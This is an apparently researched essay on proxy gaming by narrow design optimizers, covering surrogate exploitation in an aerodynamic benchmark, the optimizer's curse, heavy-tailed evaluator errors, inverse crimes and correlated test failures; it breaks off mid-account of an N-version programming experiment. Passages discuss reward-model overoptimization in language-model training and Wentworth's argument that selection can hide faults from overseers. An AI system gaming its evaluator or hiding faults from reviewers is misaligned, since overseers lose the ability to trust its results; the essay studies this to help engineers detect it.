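# When testing keeps proxy gaming by narrow design optimizers local, visible and correctable

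## Proxy gaming in engineering optimizers and the argument that testing contains it

In design optimization, software proposes engineering designs, such as the shape of a wing or the layout of a chip. It varies a design, scores each version, keeps those that score well and repeats, often many thousands of times. The score stands in for something people care about but can't measure as quickly, such as the fuel an aircraft will burn. When the score doesn't match real performance, the search can end at a design that scores well but performs badly. This is called proxy gaming, though "gaming" doesn't imply intent, since the search only keeps whatever scores highest. Engineers respond that nobody builds an aircraft straight from an optimizer's output. People first inspect the design, simulate it more carefully, build a prototype and test it.

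Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) ran various optimizers on a range of tasks from *ShapeBench*, their May 2026 benchmark of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, from wing sections to passenger cars. A glance at the design is enough to reveal proxy gaming in one case but not in another.

One task was to reshape an estate car to minimize its drag coefficient, a measure of how much air resistance a shape creates relative to its size. The software could alter 20 features of the body, such as its overall scale and the angle of the underside at the rear. A full simulation of the airflow takes about 90 processor-hours per car, so testing 5,000 candidates would take some 450,000. The optimizers instead scored each car with a neural network, which had been trained on 12,000 finished simulations and takes about a minute per car. Four different search methods all arrived at the same body, with a drag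 coefficient of about 0.065, several times lower than an ordinary car's. It had 13 of the 20 features at the limits of the permitted range, and the back of the car was so low that it had almost no clearance above the road.

Another task asked for an airfoil, the cross-section of a wing, with the most lift for its drag. Shapes were scored with NeuralFoil, a learned model that takes about a thousandth of a second per shape, and the team could check the winners with XFOIL, an established airflow program that takes about half a second. After a common polishing step, the same four methods produced nearly identical profiles, strongly curved on top, flat underneath and thin at the trailing edge. NeuralFoil estimated their lift-to-drag ratio at about 360, while XFOIL's estimate was about 327, roughly 9% lower for all four. The gap reached about 18% for some other shapes that the search passed through.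 The final profiles look like many working wing sections, so an engineer could find the 9% gap only by running XFOIL, not by looking at the shape.

Each of these search programs is a *narrow optimizer*, which searches one engineering domain for designs or control rules that score well on a fixed measure. That measure is the *proxy*, here a predicted drag coefficient or lift-to-drag ratio. The *evaluator* computes the proxy, and may be a simulator, a learned model, a test program or a physical rig. NeuralFoil and the car network are *surrogate models*, which are fast approximations of a slow simulation or experiment, usually learned from data.

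All four methods used the same evaluator and inherited its errors, so their agreement is not reassuring. The four airfoils agreed to within about 1.4% while sharing the 9% overstatement. XFOIL is itself a simulation, so the 9% measures the distance to a slower program and not directly the error for a real wing. A wing section with a ratio of 327 may still be excellent. The surrogate's accuracy can also vary noticeably with the objective. On a different airfoil task, low average drag across six lift settings, NeuralFoil stayed within 2.67% of XFOIL for the best designs of every method.

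### Local, visible, correctable

People who call proxy gaming harmless tend to picture something like the sagging car. But "harmless" covers separate properties, and a failure can have some of them without the others.

A failure is *local* if the harm stays within the design or product and does not spread through copies of it or systems that depend on it. Every failure in ShapeBench was local because nobody built any of the designs. The failure would still be local if someone used the faulty airfoil on a single experimental glider, but not if a manufacturer used the same airfoil for the blades of every turbine it shipped.

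A failure is *visible* if someone able to act notices it before serious harm is done, which depends on who is looking and at what. ShapeBench includes a set of automatic diagnostics, and when Fazliani and colleagues ran them on one of the winning cars, it passed all six feasibility checks and all four aerodynamic checks. Its drag coefficient of 0.065 passed because the check accepted anything between 0 and 1.5. Three geometry checks did raise warnings, and a language model given those warnings and pictures of the car rated the risk of surrogate exploitation as high. A pipeline with only the aerodynamic checks would have let the car through. A better simulation could not settle the matter, because the original simulations came from software under a restricted licence and the benchmark has no airflow solver for cars. The failure was visible because it happened to be grotesque, and nothing would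 have exposed a subtler one on the same task.

A failure is *correctable* if people can repair both the design and the evaluator, at bearable cost, so that the failure does not return in another form. With the airfoil this went fairly well. An unconstrained search for lift-to-drag led to predicted ratios of 400 to 700 for meaningless shapes, in a region where NeuralFoil's own estimate of its reliability falls towards zero. The team therefore changed what the optimizers maximized to

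lift-to-drag ratio − 500 × (sum of v),

where each v is the fraction by which a design breaks one constraint. One of the constraints keeps the reliability estimate above 0.90. Others govern thickness and the tendency of the wing to pitch. Breaking a single constraint completely costs 500 points, more than the largest legitimate gain the team had observed, while a slight breach costs little and still leaves the search a slope to follow. The absurd shapes disappeared and the 9% gap remained.

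The obvious repair failed on a blended-wing aircraft, a design in which body and wing merge into one surface, even though the problem was easy to see. The original task scored only skin friction, which is one part of drag, so Fazliani and colleagues tried total drag, which is closer to what a designer wants. The optimizers converged on a very stubby aircraft with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.003 to 0.004, against about 0.027 for a reference design. When the team ruled out the stubbiest proportions, the search moved to a different extreme of the permitted range, where the predicted drag was about double the previous figure and still physically implausible. They conclude that changing the objective "simply shifts which corner is exploited". Similarly, when they narrowed the permitted ranges for the car, even more of its features ended up at their limits.

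### The test-before-use argument

This section outlines the strongest version of the argument that proxy gaming in engineering is harmless because people inspect, prototype and test designs before anyone depends on them.

1. A narrow optimizer produces a description: a drawing, a file, a list of dimensions. The description does nothing until people decide to build from it.
2. Between description and use, people examine the design by means that played no part in the search. A wind tunnel or a road test measures the performance people want, or something much nearer to it than the proxy.
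3. A design that owes its score to an error in the evaluator loses that part of its score once the evaluator is out of the picture. The more it owes, the wider the gap between prediction and test, and the harder the gap is to miss. Small exploits cost little and large ones are conspicuous.
4. The optimizer has no stake in the result. It does not know that a test exists and cannot prepare for one.
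5. A failed test costs a prototype and some weeks of work. The engineers reject the design and repair the evaluator, and the next search starts from a better proxy.

On this account, proxy gaming wastes effort but hurts nobody. The argument is persuasive partly because it describes what competent engineering organizations do. ShapeBench is a small example, since a check with XFOIL found the gap with a few seconds of computing. The weakest step is probably the claim that small exploits do little harm, because the harm an error causes need not be proportional to its size. A wing that delivers 9% less lift for its drag than promised makes an aircraft burn more fuel, but a load-bearing part that is 9% weaker than promised may break.

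Drexler (2019) defends a similar position in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes automated design as a loop that generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against objectives and constraints. Designs that survive screening and comparison with rival designs may go into use, and experience in use informs later designs. He describes the goals of such work as bounded in space, time and value, which comes close to claiming that its failures stay local. He treats human oversight as part of the design task, not an impediment to it, and wants people to keep monitoring deployed systems for unanticipated failures.

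But Drexler is arguing against a different fear, that very capable design software would turn into an agent pursuing goals in the world. He does not claim that testing catches every gamed proxy. He writes that oversight of design "is not enough to avoid enormous problems", because a system can deliver what people think they want and still do harm. One of his examples is food that stimulates appetite regardless of health. A product like that can pass every test its makers thought of running, so Drexler should count as a supporter of the argument only with this reservation.

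Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a related view of AI in general. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a future in which control remains "primarily in the hands of people and organizations" and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In slides about the work, Narayanan writes of the world's preparedness for those risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." According to an outside summary of the essay, they expect institutions and regulation to slow AI's spread through safety-critical fields, so that it happens decades later than the technology would allow. This delay would leave time for testing. None of this is about design optimizers specifically. Resilience in its ordinary sense also assumes that some failures get through, so it depends more on failures staying local and correctable than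 on tests stopping all of them.

### When iteration stops working

The best-known case for doubting the test-before-use argument is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay by John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). Wentworth grants most of the argument's premises. He thinks most technical fields do well by trying designs, seeing what goes wrong and iterating until the design works. But he argues that this process fails when people cannot see what goes wrong, and he describes several ways this can happen.

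Rewarding or selecting for the absence of visible faults reduces the number of visible faults, but not necessarily the total, because some may be hidden. Wentworth stresses that selection pressure alone can produce this, even if nobody sets out to conceal anything. It is therefore less reassuring that a narrow optimizer has no information about the test.

Testing can also miss problems that nobody thinks to look for. His example is an imaginary fusion generator that works exactly as advertised in a garage, but that nobody thought to examine for use as a bomb. Other problems emerge too slowly for a short laboratory test to reveal, as the harm from leaded gasoline did. He adds that people who lack expertise in a field have trouble telling its good experts from its bad ones, so reviewers who have been asking the wrong questions won't necessarily fix the problem by bringing in a specialist.

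Wentworth writes about advanced AI and does not estimate how often iteration fails in ordinary engineering. Most of his examples are hypothetical; the main historical one is leaded gasoline. The essay establishes that iteration can fail in specific ways, but whether any of them applies to a given turbine blade or circuit depends on that design. Drexler's report and Wentworth's essay are compatible on this point, and someone judging a particular optimizer has to find out which description fits it.

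### What the argument needs in order to work

A simple piece of bookkeeping shows what to look for. Suppose an optimizer hands over N designs, and a fraction g of them owe their place to an error in the evaluator. Reviewers properly examine a fraction r of the designs, and a proper examination exposes a gamed design with probability d. The number of gamed designs that reach use is then

N × g × (1 − r × d).

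Take 100 designs, ten of them gamed. If r and d are both 0.9, about two get through. If the test repeats the evaluator's error, d is zero and all ten get through, however diligent the reviewers are. If the test is as good as before but the reviewers reach only three designs in ten, about seven get through. Suppose further that each one does damage at a rate c until someone notices, a time T later. The total harm is the number that got through, multiplied by c and by T. (Some failures do all their damage in one moment. For those, the size of that single event replaces c × T.)

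Four conditions follow from this. *Independent testing* keeps d high. The test must not share the evaluator's errors, and the optimizer must not have searched against it. *Reviewer capacity*, the number of candidate designs that qualified people can examine properly in the time available, keeps r high. *Fast feedback* keeps T short, and it also affects d, since a week-long test cannot expose a fault that takes a year to develop. *Bounded stakes per design* keep c low, so that a faulty design nobody catches does damage people can bear.

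| Condition | Property it secures | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Visible; it also gives engineers a result to repair the evaluator against | The gamed design passes with the same wrong number |
| Reviewer capacity | Visible | A good test exists and nobody applies it properly to this design |
| Fast feedback | Visible in time; correctable while few copies exist | The failure shows up after many people depend on the product |
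| Bounded stakes per design | Local; it also keeps the cost of correction bearable | A single miss is enough for serious harm |

Correctability has no row of its own because it depends on several conditions. A repair to the evaluator is a guess about what went wrong, and the next search will test that guess, as it did with the blended-wing aircraft. Engineers need a prompt, trustworthy result that shows whether the failure is gone or has only moved, and they need to be able to tolerate a few wrong guesses.

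The conditions can partly make up for one another because the terms multiply. A bottle opener doesn't need an elaborate independent test, and a bridge design can tolerate a slow review if the review is thorough and the bridge stays closed until it ends. The formula treats the detection of each gamed design as a separate event, but designs from one optimizer often share a flaw, as the four airfoils did, and a test that misses the flaw once will miss it every time. The average number of escapes can then look tolerable even though either all of the flawed designs will escape or none will.

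Learned control policies fit this scheme badly. A *learned control policy* is a trained rule that maps sensor readings to actions while a machine is running, for instance one that adjusts a vehicle's steering many times a second. Unlike a wing, whose shape is fixed when engineers approve it, an approved controller goes on to choose actions in situations that no test included, and each action takes effect before anyone can review it. Such controllers are often used for their speed, which is also why people cannot review each action in time. Drexler observes that competition favours direct AI control in tasks where people respond too slowly, such as driving vehicles, launching defensive missiles and high-frequency trading. Because the tests before approval cover only a sample of what the machine will do, a controller also needs a check on its behaviour in service, with some means of overriding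 it or shutting it off.

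## Estimating how far the winning design's score overstates its performance

An evaluator can be right on average and still be wrong about the design it ranks first. Suppose that each design's score is its true performance plus an error:

score = true value + error

Suppose too that the errors average zero over all the designs the optimizer might propose. A design can then rank first because it is good, because it has a large error in its favour, or both. Choosing the highest score therefore selects for favourable errors as well as good designs, so the winner's error is positive on average.

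Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, someone estimates the value of three options, all truly worth zero, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate overstates its option's value by 0.85 on average. If the true values differ, the best option is more likely to be chosen and the overstatement shrinks, though slowly. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the pick by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper gave this figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. The overstatement falls to 0.07 only when the true values are about three standard deviations apart.

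The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on the same problem independently, stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the decision itself may be fine. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Problems arise when someone relies on that estimate, for example to decide how much fuel an aircraft needs to carry or how thin a bracket can be.

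The same bias arises whenever people use the same data to select and evaluate. Companies that run many online experiments often keep the changes that scored best and report the effects measured in those same experiments. Mudd and colleagues (2025) find that the overstatement grows with measurement noise and with the selection threshold, and is smaller for changes whose true effect is large.

### The normal case

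If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the overstatement can be calculated from their variances. With a standard deviation of 1 for true values and 0.5 for errors, the scores have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.118. Error accounts for 0.25 of that 1.25, or one fifth. With normal distributions, the same fraction applies to individual scores, so on average a fifth of a score's distance above the mean is error.

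It remains to find how high the best of *n* scores will be. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a convenient formula for the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution:

(0.2069 × ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For 100 designs the expected maximum is about 2.50, so the winner's expected score is 2.50 × 1.118, or about 2.80. A fifth of that, 0.56, is overstatement, which leaves a true value of about 2.24. For 10,000 designs the expected maximum is about 3.86 and the winner's expected score is about 4.31, of which 0.86 is overstatement and 3.45 is true value. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of designs, and for a much worse evaluator whose errors are twice as large as the real differences between designs.

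| Designs searched | Overstatement, error 0.5 | True value, error 0.5 | Overstatement, error 2 | True value, error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.38 | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 4.49 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 3.45 | 6.89 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 | 4.35 | 8.70 | 2.17 |

With either evaluator, trying more designs raises both the winning design's true value and the overstatement in its score, in a fixed proportion. More search therefore leads to better designs even with the bad evaluator, although most of the winning score is error. If every evaluator behaved like this, proxy gaming would do little more than reduce the benefit of search.

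If the average design has a value of zero, multiplying a design's score by 0.8 gives its expected true value. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind, which starts from the value expected of a typical design and moves only part of the way towards the score. The adjustment can also change which design wins. A score of 3.5 for a novel shape, with an error of 1, shrinks to 1.75, while a score of 2.8 for a familiar shape, with an error of 0.5, shrinks only to 2.24.

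This correction requires knowing the size of the error. A team that believes its errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 will multiply the winning score by 0.94 and expect the best of 100 designs to be worth 2.64, which removes less than a third of the overstatement.

### Rare, large errors

Many evaluators have less regular errors. A simulator may be accurate for nearly every design but badly wrong for a few, perhaps because its grid is too coarse to resolve a very thin part.

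Suppose the normal errors stay at 0.5, but one design in a thousand also triggers a fault that adds 6 to its score, whether the design is good or bad. A search of 100 designs has only about a 10% chance of including one that triggers the fault, and its winner's true value averages about 2.0. A search of 10,000 will include about ten such designs, and one of them will almost certainly win. That winner will score about 7.7, much higher than the winner of the smaller search, but its true value will be only about 1.3.

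Ordinary validation would probably not reveal such a fault. An engineer who checked 100 random designs against a better simulation would have a 90% chance of seeing none of the faulty ones. The average error over all designs is 0.006, and the fault raises the standard deviation of the errors only from 0.50 to about 0.53.

Here the damage is temporary, because the fault always adds the same amount. With a million designs, about a thousand faulty ones compete with each other and the winner's true value climbs back to about 2.9. If there is always a larger error left to find, that recovery may never come. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this while studying the learned reward models that developers use to train language models. The result turns on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. An error is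 *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential, or in symbols if

e^(*tx*) × P(error > *x*) → ∞ as *x* → ∞, for every *t* > 0.

Power laws and lognormal distributions have heavy tails. Normal distributions have light ones.

One model of optimization keeps only the candidates whose score clears a threshold and then raises the threshold. Suppose the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does. (The proof needs a slightly stricter definition of "heavy".) As the threshold rises, the survivors' average true value then falls back to the average of the unselected population, however high their scores. If the errors instead have a light enough tail, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper limit, the survivors' average true value grows without limit.

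The difference comes from the most likely way to get an extreme score. When true performance and error are both normally distributed, each further step up in either one is less likely than the last, so a very high score usually means that both are high. Heavy-tailed errors don't become rare fast enough for that, so a very high score usually means an ordinary design with an enormous error.

These results describe behavior in the limit, and no engineering evaluator has an infinite range. Kwa and colleagues point out that scores over a finite set of candidates can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so what matters is whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they cover. They also note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe. Engineers can often set a bound because they know roughly what is physically possible, but a cap far above any achievable performance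 still allows large errors below it.

The reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors also requires them to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values are standard normal, errors have a standard deviation of 2 for designs whose true value lies between −1 and 1, and every other design has no error. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a mediocre design with a huge error, because a design truly worth 10 is far rarer. The engineering equivalent would be a simulator that models good designs well and some class of mediocre ones badly.

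Something similar may be happening in reward models. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous result on random text. Yet earlier experiments had shown that optimizing hard against reward models eventually worsens true performance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on true value, which would explain both findings, but they have not tested this directly.

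### Searching beyond the training data

The calculations so far treat the size of the error as a fixed property of the evaluator. With a surrogate model, the size of the error depends on which designs the optimizer explores, because the model was trained on a limited set of simulated designs and may be far less accurate for designs unlike them.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, describe the problem for on-chip inductors, the tiny metal coils in high-frequency radio circuits. A full electromagnetic simulation of a coil is slow, so designers search with a faster surrogate model. The search can converge on a coil that the surrogate predicts will meet its specification but that misses it by a wide margin in the full simulation. Song and colleagues call this the *optimization illusion*. It can happen even when the surrogate did well on coils held back from training, because those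 coils come from the same pool as the training coils and test the surrogate only in the region it already covers. A global search can leave that region, especially near the limits of achievable performance, where designers most want to go and where random sampling supplies few examples. NeuralFoil's absurd lift-to-drag predictions in ShapeBench came from such a region.

The miss can look small. In Song and colleagues' example, the predicted and simulated curves for the coil's quality factor, which measures how little energy it loses, have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the target.

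Their method has several defences. They choose half of the training designs to fill gaps in the range of performance, because designs spread evenly by shape can include very few with extreme performance. The search penalizes coils that fall outside the permitted dimensions or to which the model assigns a low probability. A full simulation checks the finished layout, and if the layout fails, the search restarts or continues with further tuning. Song and colleagues report that predictions agreed well with full simulations for an inductor and a transformer, and that their searches took two or three minutes, compared with more than a day for a genetic algorithm.

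The paper claims that the method eliminates the illusion. But it does not report how large the gap was with an ordinary surrogate, or how much each defence reduced it, so it is better evidence that the failure exists than that the method fixes it. The final full simulation is the most dependable defence because it can catch a bad coil even if all the others have failed.

### A design space small enough to check completely

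Researchers usually can't know exactly how much an optimizer loses by trusting a quick evaluator, because they don't know the best possible design. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, avoids this problem by scoring every design in a small space. The designs are genetic circuits, sets of genes that make a living cell compute a logical function, such as switching on an output only when two inputs are both present. The designer builds a circuit by choosing which "gates" to combine, where each gate is a part whose individual behaviour other researchers have measured in the laboratory. Flynn enumerated 21,362 combinations of three or four gates, from five libraries covering *E. coli*, yeast and a gut bacterium.

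A cheap simulator predicts the circuit's average output and scores the separation between "on" and "off". Flynn compared its choices with those of more detailed reference simulators. Two of these also look at the separation between on and off but take account of the variation from one living cell to another. Another predicts growth burden, meaning how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and the last predicts response time. The quantity of interest is

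regret = best reference score in the space − reference score of the cheap simulator's favourite.

Flynn divides this by the range of reference scores, so 0 means the low-compute simulator found the best design and 1 means it found the worst. Regret measures how much performance the choice gave up, whereas overstatement measures how far the winner falls short of its own score. An evaluator that overrated every design equally would cause overstatement but no regret.

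Mean regret was 0.369 over 72 comparisons, each pairing a library and circuit type with one reference. It was at least 0.5 in 25 comparisons and zero in only six. Regret depended heavily on the property being checked. On one of the measures of separation, the low-compute simulator's top-scoring design typically ranked above about 93% of designs, with a median regret of 0.195. On growth burden it ranked above about 55%, hardly better than a random pick, with a median regret of 0.467. The simulator does not model the load on the cell, so its top-scoring design can include gates that slow growth without losing score. For the yeast library, mean regret was 0.113 on separation and 0.801 on growth burden.

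Flynn then tested whether harder optimization increases regret, using language models to propose circuits and the proxy score to choose among them. In a matched control on one yeast circuit, Flynn compared the same proposals and choices with two references. As the search went on, regret on growth burden rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while regret on a measure of separation fell from 0.313 to 0.199. Because the search was identical in both comparisons, optimization pressure alone cannot explain the rise.

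The result was partly predictable, because Flynn already knew from the enumeration that the design that the low-compute simulator scored highest had a regret of 0.771 on growth burden and zero on separation. A search that gets closer to that design should also get closer to those values. The control shows that practical searches do reach it. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger of two Anthropic models in the comparison, found that exact design in 86% of runs, against 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and its average regret was higher by 0.053.

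### What reduced the loss

The simplest remedy worked best. Flynn spent 34% of the computing budget re-scoring the low-compute simulator's top designs with the reference, then chose the one with the best reference score. The table compares this with choosing by the low-compute simulator's scores alone, over 360 combinations of circuit, reference and budget. "Excess regret" is regret beyond the best that any policy achieved in the same case.

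| Reference | Mean excess regret, cheap simulator only | Mean excess regret, top designs re-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, allowing for variation (quality score) | 0.170 | 0.004 |
| Separation relative to variation | 0.189 | 0.002 |
| Growth burden | 0.447 | 0.014 |
| Response time | 0.363 | 0.038 |

Overall, the mean fell from 0.305 to 0.016, and re-scoring won in 330 of 360 cases. Its advantage over using the reference simulator throughout was much less clear. That policy had a mean of 0.034, and re-scoring beat it in 161 cases, tied in 37 and lost in 162. Flynn also chose the 34% figure using the same data, so another team should not treat it as a constant.

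Using the reference throughout can fail badly when computing time is tight. One of the detailed simulators takes about 67 times as long per design as the fast one. In a separate experiment limited to two seconds of computing, this allowed only about 32 evaluations, too few for the optimizers to make any progress. On the yeast library, they ended up with worse designs than they had found with the fast simulator alone.

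Risk-averse scoring did poorly. It runs several versions of the low-compute simulator with slightly different parameters and favours designs that do well even under the pessimistic versions. Of 608 selections made this way, 61 reduced regret, 137 increased it and 410 left it unchanged. Disagreement among the versions was almost uncorrelated with how far a design fell short on the reference (the median correlation was about 0.09). All the versions came from the same simulator, so they shared its omissions. An ensemble of simulators built on different assumptions might do better, but Flynn did not test one.

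Another approach is to train a model to predict the fast simulator's error, then subtract the prediction from the simulator's output. For the quality score, such a model explained between 52% and 97% of the variation in error on randomly chosen designs. On the designs that optimizers returned, the median was only 21%, and on the yeast library the correction was worse than none. The corresponding model for growth burden did better, explaining a median of 74% on the returned designs. The figures for returned designs are rough because each library had only 4 to 31 distinct ones, but they show that validating on random designs can overstate how well a correction works on the designs optimizers return.

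Restricting the parts a design can use doesn't remove the problem either. Flynn calculated the best result that any list of permitted gates could achieve if it were chosen with perfect knowledge of the reference scores and had to admit at least a quarter of the designs. Mean regret fell from 0.344 to 0.058, but some regret remained in 30 of 52 comparisons.

These numbers have substantial limits. Nobody built the complete circuits and tested them in a laboratory. The reference simulators combine measurements of individual gates, which introduces an unknown amount of error. The references also partly measure different properties from the proxy score. Regret on growth burden was high mostly because the simulator being optimized ignores growth, which is more a failure to specify the objective than a failure of accuracy. The separation results are a fairer test of accuracy, and regret there was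 lower.

The exact magnitudes are also sensitive to the method. The main enumeration fixes the order of the gates, although order affects how a circuit behaves. In eight comparisons for which Flynn enumerated every order, regret stayed above zero but changed by 0.273 on average, and the worst result in the study fell from 0.999 to 0.123. Dividing by the range can also make a small loss look large. One regret of 0.870 corresponds to a response only about 22% slower than the best available. Despite these limitations, re-scoring the top designs recovered most of the performance lost by relying on the low-compute simulator, at least as judged by the references.

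### Measuring the gap for a particular optimizer

An engineer can estimate the overstatement by re-scoring the optimizer's top-ranked designs with a more trustworthy evaluator and comparing the gap between the two scores with the *design margin*, the amount by which predicted performance exceeds what the job requires.

The sample has to come from the winning designs. A random sample measures the evaluator's typical error, which can be small even when the winner's error is enormous, as in the earlier example of a fault in one design per thousand. The sample should include the best designs from several separate runs, and these should differ visibly where possible, because twenty near-copies of one shape may all repeat the same error.

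Suppose a bracket must carry 10 kilonewtons and the winning design has a predicted strength of 12, which leaves a margin of 2. The engineer re-scores the top twenty designs and finds that their strength is lower than predicted by 1.0 on average and by 2.6 in the worst case, so the margin covers the average gap but not the worst one. If the team will build only the winner, the winner's own gap matters most. If it will keep using the optimizer, it should either re-score each design before accepting it or widen the margin to allow for the worst cases.

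The team can also repeat the exercise at different stages of the search, for example with the best designs after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. Normally, the gap between the original and new scores widens slowly while the re-scored performance keeps improving, so a longer search is still worthwhile. If the original score keeps climbing but the re-scored performance levels off or falls, the search is mostly finding errors in the evaluator. The team should then stop at the earlier stage or repair the evaluator before searching further.

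In Flynn's results, an automatic alarm that re-scored a few of the current top designs during the search, and went off when the two rankings disagreed, caught between 14% and 68% of problems at its best settings. A few checks that find no problem are therefore weak evidence that none exists. A sample of winners also cannot show how much better a rejected design might have been. Flynn found that samples restricted to the designs the proxy simulator ranked highest understate this gap, called regret, and that random samples estimate it better. An engineer who wants to know whether the optimizer is missing good designs needs to check some random designs as well as the winners used to measure overstatement.

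If the team uses the new scores to pick a different winner, the optimizer's curse applies again on a smaller scale. If twenty designs are equally good and the re-scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the new winner's score will be too high by about 0.37 on average. The team should therefore test the chosen design again and compare the requirement with that score, which was not used to choose it.

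## Checking that the validation test does not share the optimizer's errors

Re-scoring a winning design reveals that its first score was too high only if the second evaluator doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose a simulator divides a bracket into a mesh whose cells are too large to represent thin ribs properly, so the ribs look stronger than they are. The optimizer will favor thin ribs. If engineers then validate the winning bracket with a more detailed model of the metal but keep the same mesh, the ribs will still look too strong and the bracket will pass again.

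The test may still have a good record on randomly chosen brackets, because few of them have ribs thin enough to matter. But the optimizer's search finds the designs that do, as with the earlier fault that affected one design in a thousand.

A validation test can share much more than a mesh with the optimizer. A surrogate model learns its simulator's errors, so further runs of the same simulator show only how well the surrogate copies it. Two networks trained on the same measurements can both go wrong where the measurements are sparse. Programs from rival companies can both apply a load from the front when in service it will come from the side. If that error comes from the specification, a physical prototype test that follows the specification will repeat it.

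### The inverse crime

Numerical analysts call an extreme case of this an *inverse crime*. It can occur in work on *inverse problems*, which involve reasoning backwards from a measurement to its cause, such as from scattered sound to the shape of the object that scattered it. To test a method, analysts choose a known shape, calculate the measurement it would produce, and check whether the method recovers the shape. They commit an inverse crime if they use the same model to generate the measurement and to interpret it.

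David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term "inverse crime" in a textbook on scattering for testing an inverse solver on artificial data from a related program. They warned that such tests are trivial and said the data must come from a program with "no connection to the inverse solver". Even a shared computational grid can spoil the test. The textbook chapter *Naïve Reconstructions and Inverse Crimes* says that using the same grid to generate the data and reconstruct from them sometimes gives perfect reconstructions when the data are noise-free, which would be impossible with a real instrument.

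A small example, adapted from Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, shows what the test hides. Suppose an instrument's reading *y* depends on the true quantity *x* as

*y* = *x* + 0.2*x*²

but the engineer's model leaves out the second term and assumes that *y* = *x*. When *x* is 0.5, the instrument reads 0.55, and the engineer concludes that *x* is 0.55, which is 10% too high. If the engineer instead tests the method on artificial data from the same simplified model, it generates a reading of 0.5 and recovers exactly 0.5. The test reports no error at all, and it would do so however large the missing term was.

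Wirgin thinks that Colton and Kress's ban on testing a method with data from its own model goes too far. In one of his examples, someone tries to infer the position of a flat mirror from a reflected wave of a single frequency. Even when the same perfect model is used to generate and interpret the data, the calculation returns infinitely many possible positions, spaced half a wavelength apart. The test therefore exposes a real weakness in the method and suggests a remedy, since adding a second frequency identifies the true position. Failing such a test is informative because a method that can't recover the answer from data made by its own model won't recover it from real data. Passing shows that the program does what its developer intended, but provides very little information about the world.

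Wirgin adds that real measurements carry no risk of the inverse crime, because nobody knows the exact model that produced them. This is the best argument for physical tests, but it applies only to the object being measured. People still build and calibrate the instrument, and they can make the same mistake when they guide the work and when they check it.

### How much a second test adds

Suppose two tests miss a flaw with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that both miss it is

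P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is zero if a miss by one test makes a miss by the other no more likely. If the tests have equal miss rates and always miss the same flaws, it is 1. For two tests that each miss 5% of flaws, the formula reduces to 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Both tests miss the flaw | Second test misses a flaw that the first missed |
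|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the two tests' misses have a correlation of 0.5, about one flaw in 38 gets past both tests. Multiplying the two miss rates, which assumes the misses are independent, gives one in 400.

The last column matters most for a gamed design. If the first "test" is the optimizer's own evaluator, the search has already found a flaw that the evaluator misses, so its 95% success rate on ordinary flaws doesn't apply. Only the second test can still catch the flaw, and at a correlation of 0.5 it catches such flaws slightly less than half the time. In the earlier formula for gamed designs that reach use, *d* therefore falls from 0.95 to 0.475.

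If some flaws are harder than others for both tests to find, the tests' misses will correlate even if the tests share no component. Suppose both tests always catch the same 90% of flaws, and each independently catches a random half of the rest. Each test then misses 5% of all flaws. Multiplying those rates suggests that both tests would miss 0.25% of flaws, but they actually both miss a quarter of the hard flaws, or 2.5% of all flaws, which is ten times as many.

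Estimating the correlation directly requires many known flaws that at least one test missed, and good tests miss few. Butler and Finelli make a related point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that at the extreme reliabilities such software needs, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

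### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

That assumption underlies *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting system takes the majority answer. Some of its supporters also proposed testing software by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and treating matching answers as correct, so nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand.

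Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were strictly told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated trials before it entered the experiment. Each version got a different set of trials, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes that the experiment was meant to detect.

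The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million trials. Each version had to produce 241 results per input, and a discrepancy in any one of them counted as a failure.

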